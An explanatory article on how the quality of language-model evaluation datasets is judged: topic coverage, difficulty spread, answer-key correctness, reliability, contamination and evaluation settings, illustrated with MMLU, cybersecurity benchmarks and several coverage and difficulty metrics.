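# The quality of evaluation datasets for language models: topic coverage, difficulty and correct answers

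## What is an evaluation dataset, and what makes one good?

An evaluation dataset for language models is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to estimate what a model can do. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that take in text and produce more text. Developers cannot tell what a model can do by reading its code, so they, like buyers and government testing institutes, compare models by their scores on shared sets of questions. A benchmark is the dataset together with the rules for running and scoring models on it. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark in nearly the same way, as one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a method for combining the results.

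*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks. The dataset has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. University students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The test set contains 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 per subject. Random guessing scores 25%. Untrained online workers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts in each subject would score about 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%. Models have improved greatly since then, but much of the research on dataset quality still uses MMLU.

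### One item, from prompt to leaderboard

An item is one question or task in a dataset, including everything the model receives with it. The post *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, contains a typical MMLU item. The question is how glucose is transported into the muscle cell, and there are four options: (A) through transporter proteins called GLUT4, (B) only when insulin is present, (C) through an enzyme called hexokinase, and (D) through "monocarbylic [sic] acid transporters". The answer key, meaning the answer recorded as correct, is A.

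The evaluator first turns the item into a prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues' prompt begins with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the glucose question with its lettered options, and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The evaluator's software compares only the probabilities for A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's response. The model gets one point if that response is A and none otherwise.

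The grader determines whether a response is correct. In this case it simply compares two letters. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a short program has to find the final letter in the text. On programming tasks the grader is often a set of software tests that run the model's code, and on open-ended questions it may be a second language model. Simple comparison is still the most common method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used a model as a judge.

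The benchmark score is the share of items that the model answered correctly. One item changes the score on the whole MMLU test set by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but it changes the score on a 100-item subject by one percentage point. A few bad questions therefore affect subject scores much more than the overall score. A leaderboard ranks models by score, so a model's place depends on the other models' scores too.

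An evaluation dataset is meant to measure a general ability, called its construct, rather than just a model's performance on particular questions. For MMLU, the construct is roughly the academic and professional knowledge that a model picked up from its training text. No one can observe a construct directly. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items that could have represented the same ability. The quality of a dataset depends on how well its sample represents that ability.

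### Three qualities

A high-quality evaluation dataset is usually expected to reliably reflect what models can do, keep bias low and allow fair comparisons between models, according to Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Better Datasets Start From RefineLab*, introduces software for repairing datasets and notes that there is "no formal standard" for what this requires of a dataset.

Official guidance has since begun to appear. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a voluntary draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". An international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES, followed with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to consider a benchmark's coverage, its range of difficulty, the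 number and diversity of its items, and the risk that models trained on them, and to inspect items by hand where possible. The document sets no thresholds for these criteria and does not cover building new datasets.

Without a standard for what makes a dataset good, it helps to check its coverage, difficulty and correctness separately. A dataset can do well on any two of these and still fail on the third.

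Coverage is how closely the topics and skills in a dataset match those it is supposed to test. A 200-item test of world geography could have a correct answer key and questions ranging from capital cities to obscure river systems, but still have poor coverage because 180 of the items are about Europe. A model that can't answer questions about Africa or Asia could score 90% by getting the European items right, and a reader of the leaderboard would wrongly conclude that it is good at world geography.

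Useful difficulty means that the items are neither too easy nor too hard for the dataset's purpose. Suppose a 200-item chemistry test follows the school syllabus exactly, and two chemists have confirmed every answer. A company uses it to compare two models, which score 96% and 97%. The test is nearly useless for choosing between them, even though it is fair and accurate. It might work very well for comparing two much weaker models, so whether the test is too easy depends on the models being tested.

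The answer key and the grader both have to be correct. Suppose a test of tax law has balanced topics and a good spread of difficulty, but its compiler copied the answers from a textbook that predates a change in the law. Twenty of its 200 answers are now wrong. A model that knows the current law loses 20 points, while a model that learned only the old rules loses none. Even when the key is correct, a grader can mark right answers wrong, for example by accepting only "0.5" and rejecting "1/2". An item is flawed if its wording, answer key or grader can cause a right response to count as wrong or a wrong one to count as right.

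A dataset can fall short on topic coverage, difficulty and correct answers at once. Luo and colleagues report that MMLU's College Chemistry questions include no biochemistry and almost no organic chemistry, and are mostly of medium difficulty. Across MMLU as a whole, an estimated 6.49% of questions contain errors, according to Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. The criticisms of College Chemistry depend on the targets chosen. Luo and colleagues compared its topics with MIT's undergraduate curriculum and its difficulty with a profile meant to push models to their limits. Someone with a different purpose could choose other targets and find less to criticize, but that purpose would not as easily excuse wrong answers in the key.

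### Reliability and validity

Researchers in psychology and education, who have worried about tests for much longer than AI researchers have, ask whether a score is reliable, meaning it would repeat if someone measured again, and whether it is valid, meaning it measures what people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues say a benchmark has construct validity to the degree that its scores are evidence for claims about the ability in question. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, random errors, which differ from one run to the next, reduce reliability, while systematic errors, which push the score the same way every time, reduce validity.

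"Would the score repeat?" is itself ambiguous, because it could mean repeating the same questions or drawing new ones of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* keeps these apart under the names benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger, since it includes the luck of which questions ended up in the dataset. A simple estimate of that uncertainty is the standard error: the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, where n is the number of items. For a model that gets a share p of its items right, this comes to

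√(p(1 − p) / n).

GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, has 198 items. A score of 77% on it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 83%. On MMLU's 14,079 test items, the interval for the same score would extend less than one point either way. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

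Two datasets with the same average score can also be unreliable in different ways. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, and a group of models averaged about 83% on each. On word problems about small tables, the models tended to get the same question either always right or always wrong. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were more likely to change their answers between runs. Repeating the test would help make the average for the logic questions more reliable. For the table problems, adding questions would improve reliability more than repeating the test.

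*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on the use of language models in psychology research, restates an old rule of test theory that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. This is because random error weakens every correlation. The observed correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two tests measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of 0.7, their scores will correlate at only 0.7. Even a perfectly reliable test can be invalid, because it can consistently measure the wrong thing.

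Coverage mainly affects what test designers call content validity, which is whether the items represent all the important parts of the construct. The geography test above would give the same inflated score on every run. Adding more questions about Europe would narrow the score's confidence interval but would not make the test a better measure of knowledge of the world.

When the aim is to rank models, a test that is too easy for them can be unreliable. The two chemistry models that scored 96% and 97% differ by two questions out of 200. If those scores are their true abilities and their mistakes are independent, the weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one on about a third of fresh 200-question sets. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the same point in *EvalSafetyGap* about real benchmarks on which the top models score close together, where the gaps may be no larger than the effects of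 uncertainty and small differences in procedure. An easy test also has a validity problem if people draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example by treating a perfect score on school chemistry as good evidence of expertise in chemistry.

Wrong answer keys mostly damage validity. The outdated tax answers are wrong in every run, so the scores are consistent but always off by the same amount. Graders can damage validity or make scores inconsistent. A rule that wrongly rejects "1/2" will do so every time, whereas a language model used as a judge may accept a response in one run and reject the identical response in the next.

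### When the dataset is not to blame

A score can mislead even if every item in the dataset is sound. The two main causes are contamination, where the model was trained on the test items, and differences in how evaluators run the model. Both are separate from flaws in the dataset and need different remedies, since correcting the answer key, for example, does not help when a model has memorised it.

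Contamination depends on both the model and the dataset, since a question that fairly tests one model may only test another's memory. MMLU is heavily exposed because its questions came from public websites. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the exact text of the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions met that test. This shows that those answers were available online, but not that any given model trained on them.

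The best evidence so far suggests that contamination rarely changes how models rank. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the answers of 47 public models to original and reworded versions of the same items, on four benchmarks including MMLU. A model that has memorised an item, rather than learned the skill it tests, should do better on the original wording. Rewording can also make an item harder for every model, so they subtracted the gap found in an uncontaminated model. They then checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The remaining gap averaged 18.7 percentage points for those models, and about zero for models trained only on legitimate practice questions.

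The 47 public models ranked almost identically on the original and reworded items, with a correlation of 0.997, and none moved more than three places. Contamination that all models share raises their scores without changing their order. Uneven contamination can change the order. One of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when the items were reworded. The public models are old, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not apply to the models that people compare today.

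Run settings are everything that an evaluator chooses about how to put the items to the model and read its responses. In 2023 Hugging Face looked into why Meta's LLaMA-65B model scored much lower on its leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. It ran the same MMLU questions through three pieces of evaluation software:

| Model | Original MMLU code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
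| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM required the model to produce the right letter, so a model got no credit if its most likely next word was something other than a letter. The harness compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. Under the harness's method, Falcon-40B, a smaller model from another developer, scored higher than LLaMA-65B, although the items and answers were the same. EleutherAI's volunteers later changed the harness to match the original code. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, later reported MMLU results for the major models with standardized prompts, because most developers had not used an open evaluation framework.

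It is less clear how much the prompt still matters. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that prompt design shifted scores by 5 to 9 percentage points across four benchmarks, including MMLU. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average scores between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond for one of OpenAI's open models, tested with different prompts and sampling settings. With only 198 questions, that spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, since a real effect of five points would be hard to detect on a dataset that small.

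When a model works as an agent, the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, has the larger effect on its score. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers, some providers returned error messages or cut responses short, and each failed request counted as a wrong answer.

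## How is topic coverage measured?

Researchers measure topic coverage by choosing a list of topics or skills and labeling each item with the ones it belongs to. They then compare each topic's share of the items with a target distribution, meaning the shares the dataset should have for a stated purpose. The list and the target are matters of judgment, so two people who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset.

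### Choosing topics and labelling items

Some researchers take their topic list from an existing classification. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in an environment such as a web browser. They used O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, to make one list of 23 job families, such as management and legal work, and another of 41 skills, such as getting information. Other researchers build the list from the texts. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) had a language model suggest topics for texts from eleven collections about climate change and merge the ones that overlapped. They then refined the result by hand into 25 topics.

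Measured coverage depends heavily on how detailed the list of topics is. If "chemistry" is a single topic, a test with no organic chemistry can count as covering chemistry completely. A very detailed list has the opposite problem, because a small dataset will always miss some topics.

Labelling thousands of items by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it and then check a sample of its labels. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to label about 10,000 tasks sampled from 72,342. Two people then checked 90 of them and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Many items belong to more than one topic. Liu and colleagues allowed up to three topics per item, ranked by relevance and weighted 3:2:1, so the first of three topics counts for half of the item and the last for a sixth.

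Model labels are less reliable when an item gives little detail. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated test prompts for school social workers who use chatbots to think through what they have seen in classrooms. Three language models labelled the people, behaviours and interpretations in each prompt. Two models agreed on at least one label 94% of the time on long, detailed prompts, but only 30% of the time on prompts of one to three sentences. The drop was mostly because one model labelled the short prompts differently from the other two.

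### Where targets come from

A curriculum is the most convenient target for an academic subject, since a university has already decided what students should learn. Luo and colleagues, for example, compared MMLU's chemistry questions with MIT's undergraduate curriculum. Textbooks can also serve as targets. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLAME, a method in which language models write and check exam questions based on textbook chapters. Experts chose three textbooks on machine learning and two on finance, and the chapters became the topics. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks inherit the books' perspectives and possible biases. Curricula and textbooks also don't show how often people use the material after their studies.

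Expert lists can include things that no published source contains. Truong and colleagues filled in a template with the people who might appear in a prompt, the behaviours a social worker might observe, and the ways to interpret them. They based their draft on earlier research at a social work organisation and refined it with six of its social workers until everyone agreed. The workers often described a child's "brainstate", a concept from training they had all taken. A model given only a short description and three examples never used the concept in the prompts it wrote, but a model given the completed template did. Only nine people, all from one organisation, took part in the study, so another organisation's list might look quite different.

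Expert lists and classifications also tend to give the topics that belong in a dataset but not the share of each, so someone has to choose the shares. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, built a dataset for testing routers, which are programs that decide which language model should answer a query. They took their topics from the Dewey Decimal Classification, which many libraries use to shelve books, but left out religion. They set the ratio of science to humanities questions at 2:1, though 1:1 would also have been reasonable.

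Occupational statistics do supply shares. Wang and colleagues compared the agent benchmarks with US employment and found that the benchmarks concentrate heavily on computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of jobs. Other fields get very little attention even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
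| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Wang and colleagues think convenience explains much of this imbalance, because programming tasks are easy to state and their results are easy to check. They also point out that software skills are useful in many other fields, so the imbalance may be somewhat less serious than it looks. The employment target covers only paid work in the United States, which leaves out students, hobbyists and people with questions about their health. Management makes up a larger share of wages than of jobs, so a target based on wages instead of jobs would include more management tasks.

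Records of real use come closest to showing what people want from a language model. Liu and colleagues collected about 6,000 climate questions from two public logs of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and from ClimateQ&A, a French climate chatbot. They compared these with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from graduate-level textbooks. Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the users' questions. Users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covers. Topic shares were very similar across the three sources of user questions, with cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.98 (1 would mean identical proportions), so the result doesn't depend on one unusual group of users.

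Chatbot logs may overrepresent the questions people expect chatbots to answer well. Liu and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that questions people asked each other in four Reddit climate forums had a similar mix of topics. Logs also leave out people who don't use chatbots, and they weight questions by how often people ask them rather than by how much depends on the answer. A rare question about whether two medicines are safe together may matter more than a thousand requests for a birthday poem. User questions are hard to turn into a benchmark because they don't come with an answer key. ClimaQA may still be a good test of graduate climate science, but it is a poor guide to how well a model serves the public. Researchers disagree about whether every dataset should try to match public use.

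Researchers can also use these records just to look for gaps, without calculating target shares. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) drew on surveys and usage logs to identify six common uses of language models: summarization, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. It picked out well-matched benchmarks for four of the six. *BenchBrowser* (2026) is a search tool that retrieves existing benchmark items for a given topic, skill or use, so that people can check whether any of them test it. Its developers' test queries included 50 skills drawn from an analysis of real model use.

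### Three measures of coverage

Suppose a dataset has 100 items on three topics, split 60, 40 and 0, and the target split is 40, 40 and 20. Researchers can measure the mismatch in several ways.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the distance between two sets of shares. Write pᵢ for topic i's share of the dataset, tᵢ for its target share, and mᵢ for the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ tᵢ log₂(tᵢ / mᵢ),

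where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. The result is 0 if the shares match exactly and 1 bit if the dataset and the target have no topics in common. In the example the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(1.2), or about 0.158. The second is 0.4 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(2), or about 0.071. Half of their total is about 0.11 bits.

Most of the 0.11 divergence comes from the missing topic. A topic that is absent from the dataset always adds half of its target share, here 0.10, while the surplus in the first topic adds only about 0.01. Replacing ten items from the first topic with ten from the third would cut the divergence to less than 0.02. JSD is therefore much more sensitive to missing topics than to moderate imbalances, which is usually desirable.

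Normalised entropy needs no target at all. It measures how evenly the items are spread over N topics:

H / log N, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

This measure is 1 when every topic has the same share of questions and 0 when one topic has all of them. Islam and colleagues used it to compare FLAME, their machine learning benchmark, with earlier benchmarks. FLAME has 970 questions and scored 0.979. The 85 questions on AI and machine learning in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, scored 0.809, and the 21 in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, scored 0.675.

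This comparison favours FLAME in two ways. The topic list came from the same chapters as the FLAME questions, so an even spread across the topics was part of FLAME's design. Also, a very small set of questions can't score near 1 on a long list of topics. With 21 questions and 40 topics, for example, the highest possible score is log 21 / log 40, or about 0.83. The measure still shows that the 21 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are too few to test a model's knowledge of machine learning well, but that exam was never meant to cover the field chapter by chapter.

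A more basic problem is that entropy is highest when all topics have equal shares, even if the target shares are unequal. Suppose that 80% of the questions to a company's help desk are about passwords, 10% about printers and 10% about email. A dataset that matches these shares has a normalised entropy of 0.58. The 60, 40 and 0 dataset scores higher, at 0.61, even though it omits a topic.

The last measure asks whether each topic has enough items. Truong and colleagues define coverage for a chosen minimum k, with partial credit for groups that fall short. If n(g) is the number of items in group g, and G is the number of groups, their formula is equivalent to

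Coverage(k) = (1 / G) Σ min(n(g) / k, 1).

When k is 1, this is the share of groups that have at least one item. In their study, a group is a combination, such as a teacher, a behaviour and an interpretation of that behaviour. With k = 1, the 100 prompts from the completed template scored 0.23, and the 100 from the short description scored 0.16. Both scores are low because there are so many combinations, some of which may rarely occur in a classroom. The 0.16 is less certain because the short prompts were the ones the labelling models disagreed on.

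The table applies all three measures to several datasets of 100 items, with the 40, 40 and 20 target from before.

| Items per topic | JSD from target (bits) | Normalised entropy | Coverage(1) | Coverage(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 0 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 59, 40, 1 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

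A single item on the third topic is enough for a full Coverage(1) score, but one question is too few to judge a model's ability. The value of k should depend on how precise the topic scores need to be. If a model gets about 80% of a topic's questions right, its score on ten items has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 64 items.

Coverage(k) also doesn't measure how many items a category has beyond the minimum. Wang and colleagues measure coverage as the share of categories that a benchmark touches at all, which is much like Coverage(1). By that measure, the 43 agent benchmarks together cover 85.4% of the listed skills. But the benchmarks mostly test just two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job.

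### The missing chemistry in MMLU

MMLU's College Chemistry questions include no biochemistry and little organic chemistry. Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of them cover organic chemistry, which usually makes up more than 10% of a college curriculum. They also compared the subset with three other chemistry curricula and found a JSD of 0.194 for a course in general chemistry, 0.223 for one that emphasises physical chemistry, and 0.249 for one on organic and inorganic chemistry. If 100 questions were drawn at random from a five-topic curriculum, their JSD from that curriculum would be about 0.007 on average, so chance can't explain any of these figures.

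The lack of organic chemistry is the more serious gap because it conflicts with MMLU's own list of subjects, in which College Chemistry consists of analytical, organic, inorganic and physical chemistry. The same list puts introductory biochemistry under College Medicine, so the lack of biochemistry conflicts only with MIT's way of dividing up the sciences and matters mainly to someone who reads the College Chemistry score alone.

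An average can hide gaps like these. For MMLU as a whole, Luo and colleagues report a divergence of only 0.046 from a target that combines college curricula, high-school Advanced Placement guidelines and guides to professional exams. OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, had a divergence of 0.300. Software can now add and remove questions to bring such figures close to zero, but this helps only if the target suits the dataset's purpose.

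### Knowledge and analysis in cybersecurity benchmarks

Coverage applies to skills as well as topics. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and sorted their questions into two kinds. A knowledge question asks for a fact, such as a desirable property of a biometric system like a fingerprint scanner. An analytical question requires some reasoning about material in the prompt, such as working out how severe a software vulnerability is from its description.

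In four of the eight benchmarks (RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, SecBench and the computer security questions from MMLU), more than 95% of the questions were knowledge questions. More than 95% of AthenaBench's questions were analytical. A high score on CyberMetric is therefore weak evidence that a model could investigate an attack, and a high score on AthenaBench shows little about how many security facts the model knows.

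Four language models labelled a sample of 2,155 questions by majority vote. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.753 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the models could share the same mistakes, and all four were among the ten models that the audit tested. Berriche and colleagues therefore treat the labels as an estimate. Still, where a share is above 95%, the labellers would have to be very wrong for the benchmark to be balanced.

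The audit also looked for wrong answer keys by flagging questions where at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same answer and it differed from the key. GPT-5.4 checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions against authoritative sources, such as official vulnerability databases, and found that the key was wrong in 238 of them (23.8%). One question asked for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key listed 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52.

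The audit checked only questions on which the models had already disagreed with the key, so 23.8% is not the benchmarks' error rate. In 65.4% of the checked cases, the key was right and the models were wrong. The rest were unclear, or neither answer was correct. Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46.

AthenaBench had 795 of the 1,140 flags. Hard analytical questions tend to get more flags, so this doesn't prove that AthenaBench has the worst answer key. But its answers most need checking, and it also has the most analytical questions. Replacing knowledge questions with analytical ones to improve coverage could therefore make a dataset's answer key less reliable.

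### Why a topic label may not show what an item tests

Two questions on the same topic can require very different things from a model. Liu and colleagues found that even within atmospheric science, the benchmark's questions and users' questions differed in the kind of help requested. Across all topics, about 60% of the benchmark's questions were requests to look up a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. Adding policy questions would fix the benchmark's topic shares, but the benchmark would still mostly test recall.

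A label can also be wrong about the ability a question tests. *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers instead of labels. It applies a form of item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulty together. BenchMIRT allows for several abilities. It estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates language models that are strong in each ability from those that are weak. If the language models that answer a question correctly are mostly the ones that do well on a certain group of other questions, the method infers that the questions all draw on the same ability.

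Ai2 applied this to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of which test general reasoning and ten safety. Without any information about which was which, the method found two main dimensions, and the researchers identified them as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks lined up with their intended purpose, but some did not:

- **BBQ** tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually group it with safety benchmarks. Scores on it tracked general reasoning much more closely than safety. One question involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model can fail it just by losing track of who is who.
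- **WMDP** tests for dangerous knowledge, for example about biological agents, and a model does well by not providing it. Better reasoning went with lower scores.
- **HarmBench** tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Its questions about phishing and malware tracked safety, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics did so much less.
- **WildJailbreak** mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model ought to answer. The harmful requests tracked safety, and the harmless ones tracked general reasoning.

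An evaluator who labelled all of these items "safety" and counted them would overestimate how much of the dataset measures safety. Ai2 says this means one score can combine several signals, not that the benchmarks are necessarily flawed.

BenchMIRT can't replace topic labels, however, because it detects only the differences that separate the models in its sample. It found two dimensions in a collection of reasoning and safety benchmarks. Questions on law and chemistry could both fall under general reasoning if the same models did well on both, even though a law firm would care about only the law questions. Similarly, in the cybersecurity audit, a single dimension explained 95% of the variation in ten models' scores across 23 tasks, from recalling facts to identifying attackers. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 to small models with 8 billion parameters, and such large differences in overall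 strength make finer differences between their skills hard to see.

### How topic weights can decide a ranking

Topic shares matter for rankings because they act as weights. When every item counts equally, a topic with twice as many items as another counts twice as much toward the overall score, even if no one intended it.

The mix of topics in a dataset can change which model ranks higher, even if every question and answer key is perfect. Suppose model A scores 90 on the first of two topics and 60 on the second, while model B scores 80 on both. If the first topic makes up a share w of the items, A's overall score is 90w + 60(1 − w), or 60 + 30w, and B's is 80. A leads only if w is greater than two thirds. If each topic has half the items, B wins by 80 to 75, and if the first topic has three quarters of them, A wins by 82.5 to 80.

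The choice of topic weights can change the order of two models only if each is better on at least one topic. Real models do have different strengths. On FLAME's machine learning questions, Islam and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems but differed considerably on online and sequential learning. The ranking of their 12 models on a single topic often differed from the overall ranking, though some of this is probably noise because each topic has a limited number of questions.

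Readers can choose their own weights when a benchmark publishes separate topic scores. A company that expects 70% of its questions to be about the first topic can calculate that A would score 81 and B 80, even if the benchmark has equal numbers of questions on each topic. This works only if every important topic has enough questions for a usable score. A drug company that cares mainly about organic chemistry could not do this with MMLU's College Chemistry questions, because almost none are about organic chemistry.

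## How is difficulty measured, and what spread is useful?

An item's difficulty depends on who is answering it, so any difficulty scale is relative to a group of people or models. Researchers place items on a scale by counting how many models fail them, by using human results or levels of training, by asking a language model which of two items is harder, or by applying item response theory (IRT) to a table of right and wrong answers. These methods often give different results for the same items. The best spread of difficulty depends on the dataset's purpose, since a spread that works well for comparing today's best models is poor for tracking progress over several years.

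### The share of models that fail

The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of models that get an item wrong. If 15 of 20 models fail an item, its difficulty is 0.75. This requires no human data or judgement, but the result depends on the chosen models as much as on the item. With 20 stronger models, the same item would look easier.

The measure also needs many results for each item. The table in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* has results from 19 models and model combinations on 1,792 of that exam's questions. The share of these that solved a question ranges from 0% to 100%, but 61% of the table's cells are empty, so the average question has only about seven results. With seven results, a solve rate of 50% has a standard error of about 19 percentage points.

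Empty cells, where a model hasn't tried a question, can also bias the comparison. Suppose only strong models tried question A, only weak models tried question B, and half of each group failed. The questions have the same failure share, but A is clearly harder. For this reason, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a difficulty measure should consider how capable the failing models are, as well as how many fail.

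### Difficulty for people

Exam boards measure difficulty by trying questions out on people. One public dataset contains 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), each with results from more than 300 medical students. Competitions also provide human results. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection of six problem sets with difficulty labels. The labels for mathematics contests, programming contests and chess puzzles come from human results, while those for the other three sets come from language models' results, so "hard" doesn't mean the same thing across the collection.

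When no one has tried the questions, dataset builders often label difficulty by level of training, such as "high school" or "graduate", or by an estimate of the effort a professional would need. These labels are coarse, and builders who use them assume that what takes people longer to learn is also harder for a model.

The assumption that questions hard for people are also hard for language models often fails. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), Claude Opus 5 read hundreds of exam questions along with their real difficulty and described what the hard ones had in common. Longer questions were not generally harder. Some questions were hard because they depended on an obscure fact. One asks which condition in a woman's medical history rules out a copper IUD, and the answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. Few examinees learn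 this, but a language model that has read it only has to recall it.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model difficulty on a larger scale, using the 667 USMLE questions, 793 English reading questions from Cambridge, and more than 2,700 questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. More than 20 models read each question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it. The rank correlation between these estimates and real difficulty averaged 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It was 0.41 on SAT mathematics but only 0.13 on the medical questions. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44, higher than the newer GPT-5 at 0.34.

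Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions, and used IRT to calculate how hard each question was for the models. This measure matched human difficulty even less closely than the models' estimates did, because the models easily answered many questions that students found hard. The models' estimates agreed more with each other than with the students' results, so averaging the estimates of several models does little to bring them closer to those results.

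Newer models are somewhat better at estimating human difficulty. Claude Opus 5's ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.44 on 201 of the USMLE questions, and at 0.49 on questions from a certification exam for physician assistants (PANCE). GPT-5's correlation on the full USMLE set was 0.36. Even a correlation of 0.49 leaves a lot of disagreement about individual questions.

How difficult people find a question is the right measure for claims that compare a model with people, such as the claim that it can do what a second-year medical student can do. However, it only weakly predicts which questions will distinguish one language model from another.

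### Asking a model which item is harder

Language models can also compare items two at a time, and a formula can turn their verdicts into ratings. Luo and colleagues use the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. A new question "plays" against questions whose ratings are already fixed, and it wins if the judging model considers it harder. If the new question has rating e and its opponent has rating f, the expected result is

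p = 1 / (1 + 10^((f − e)/η)),

and the new rating is e + K(r − p), where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K and η are constants that set the size of each step and the width of the scale. Take the common chess values of K = 32 and η = 400, a new question at 1500 and an opponent at 1700. The expected result is 0.24, so a win raises the new question's rating by about 24 points. After enough comparisons, cut-offs on the scale sort the questions into easy, medium and difficult.

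The Bradley–Terry model uses nearly the same formula but fits all the comparisons at once, so their order doesn't matter. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, uses it to rate the difficulty of queries. Three language models compared pairs from a pool of 4,212 queries. The models were instructed to judge difficulty by the effort an analyst would need for a complete answer, and not to assume that a long query was hard.

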